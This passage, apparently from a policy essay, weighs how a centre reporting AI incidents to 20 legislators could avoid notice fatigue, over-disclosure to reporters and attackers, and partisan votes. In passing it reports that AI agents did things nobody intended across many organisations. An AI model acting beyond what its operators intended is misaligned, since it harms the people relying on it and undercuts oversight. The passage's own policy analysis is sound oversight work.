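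Too many reports would be a less obvious problem. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. If each incident produced a separate notice, the 20 legislators would stop reading them and leave the work to their advisers. The signs would be falling attendance and more unanswered questions. The centre could send fewer notices by combining incidents that had the same cause.

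Finally, the public notices might give away too much. If reporters regularly named the right company within a day or two, or attackers began probing a product soon after a notice appeared, the centre would need to publish less detail or wait longer. Votes on extending restrictions would also need watching, because members who always split along party lines, whatever the danger, would be voting on the politics of the finding.
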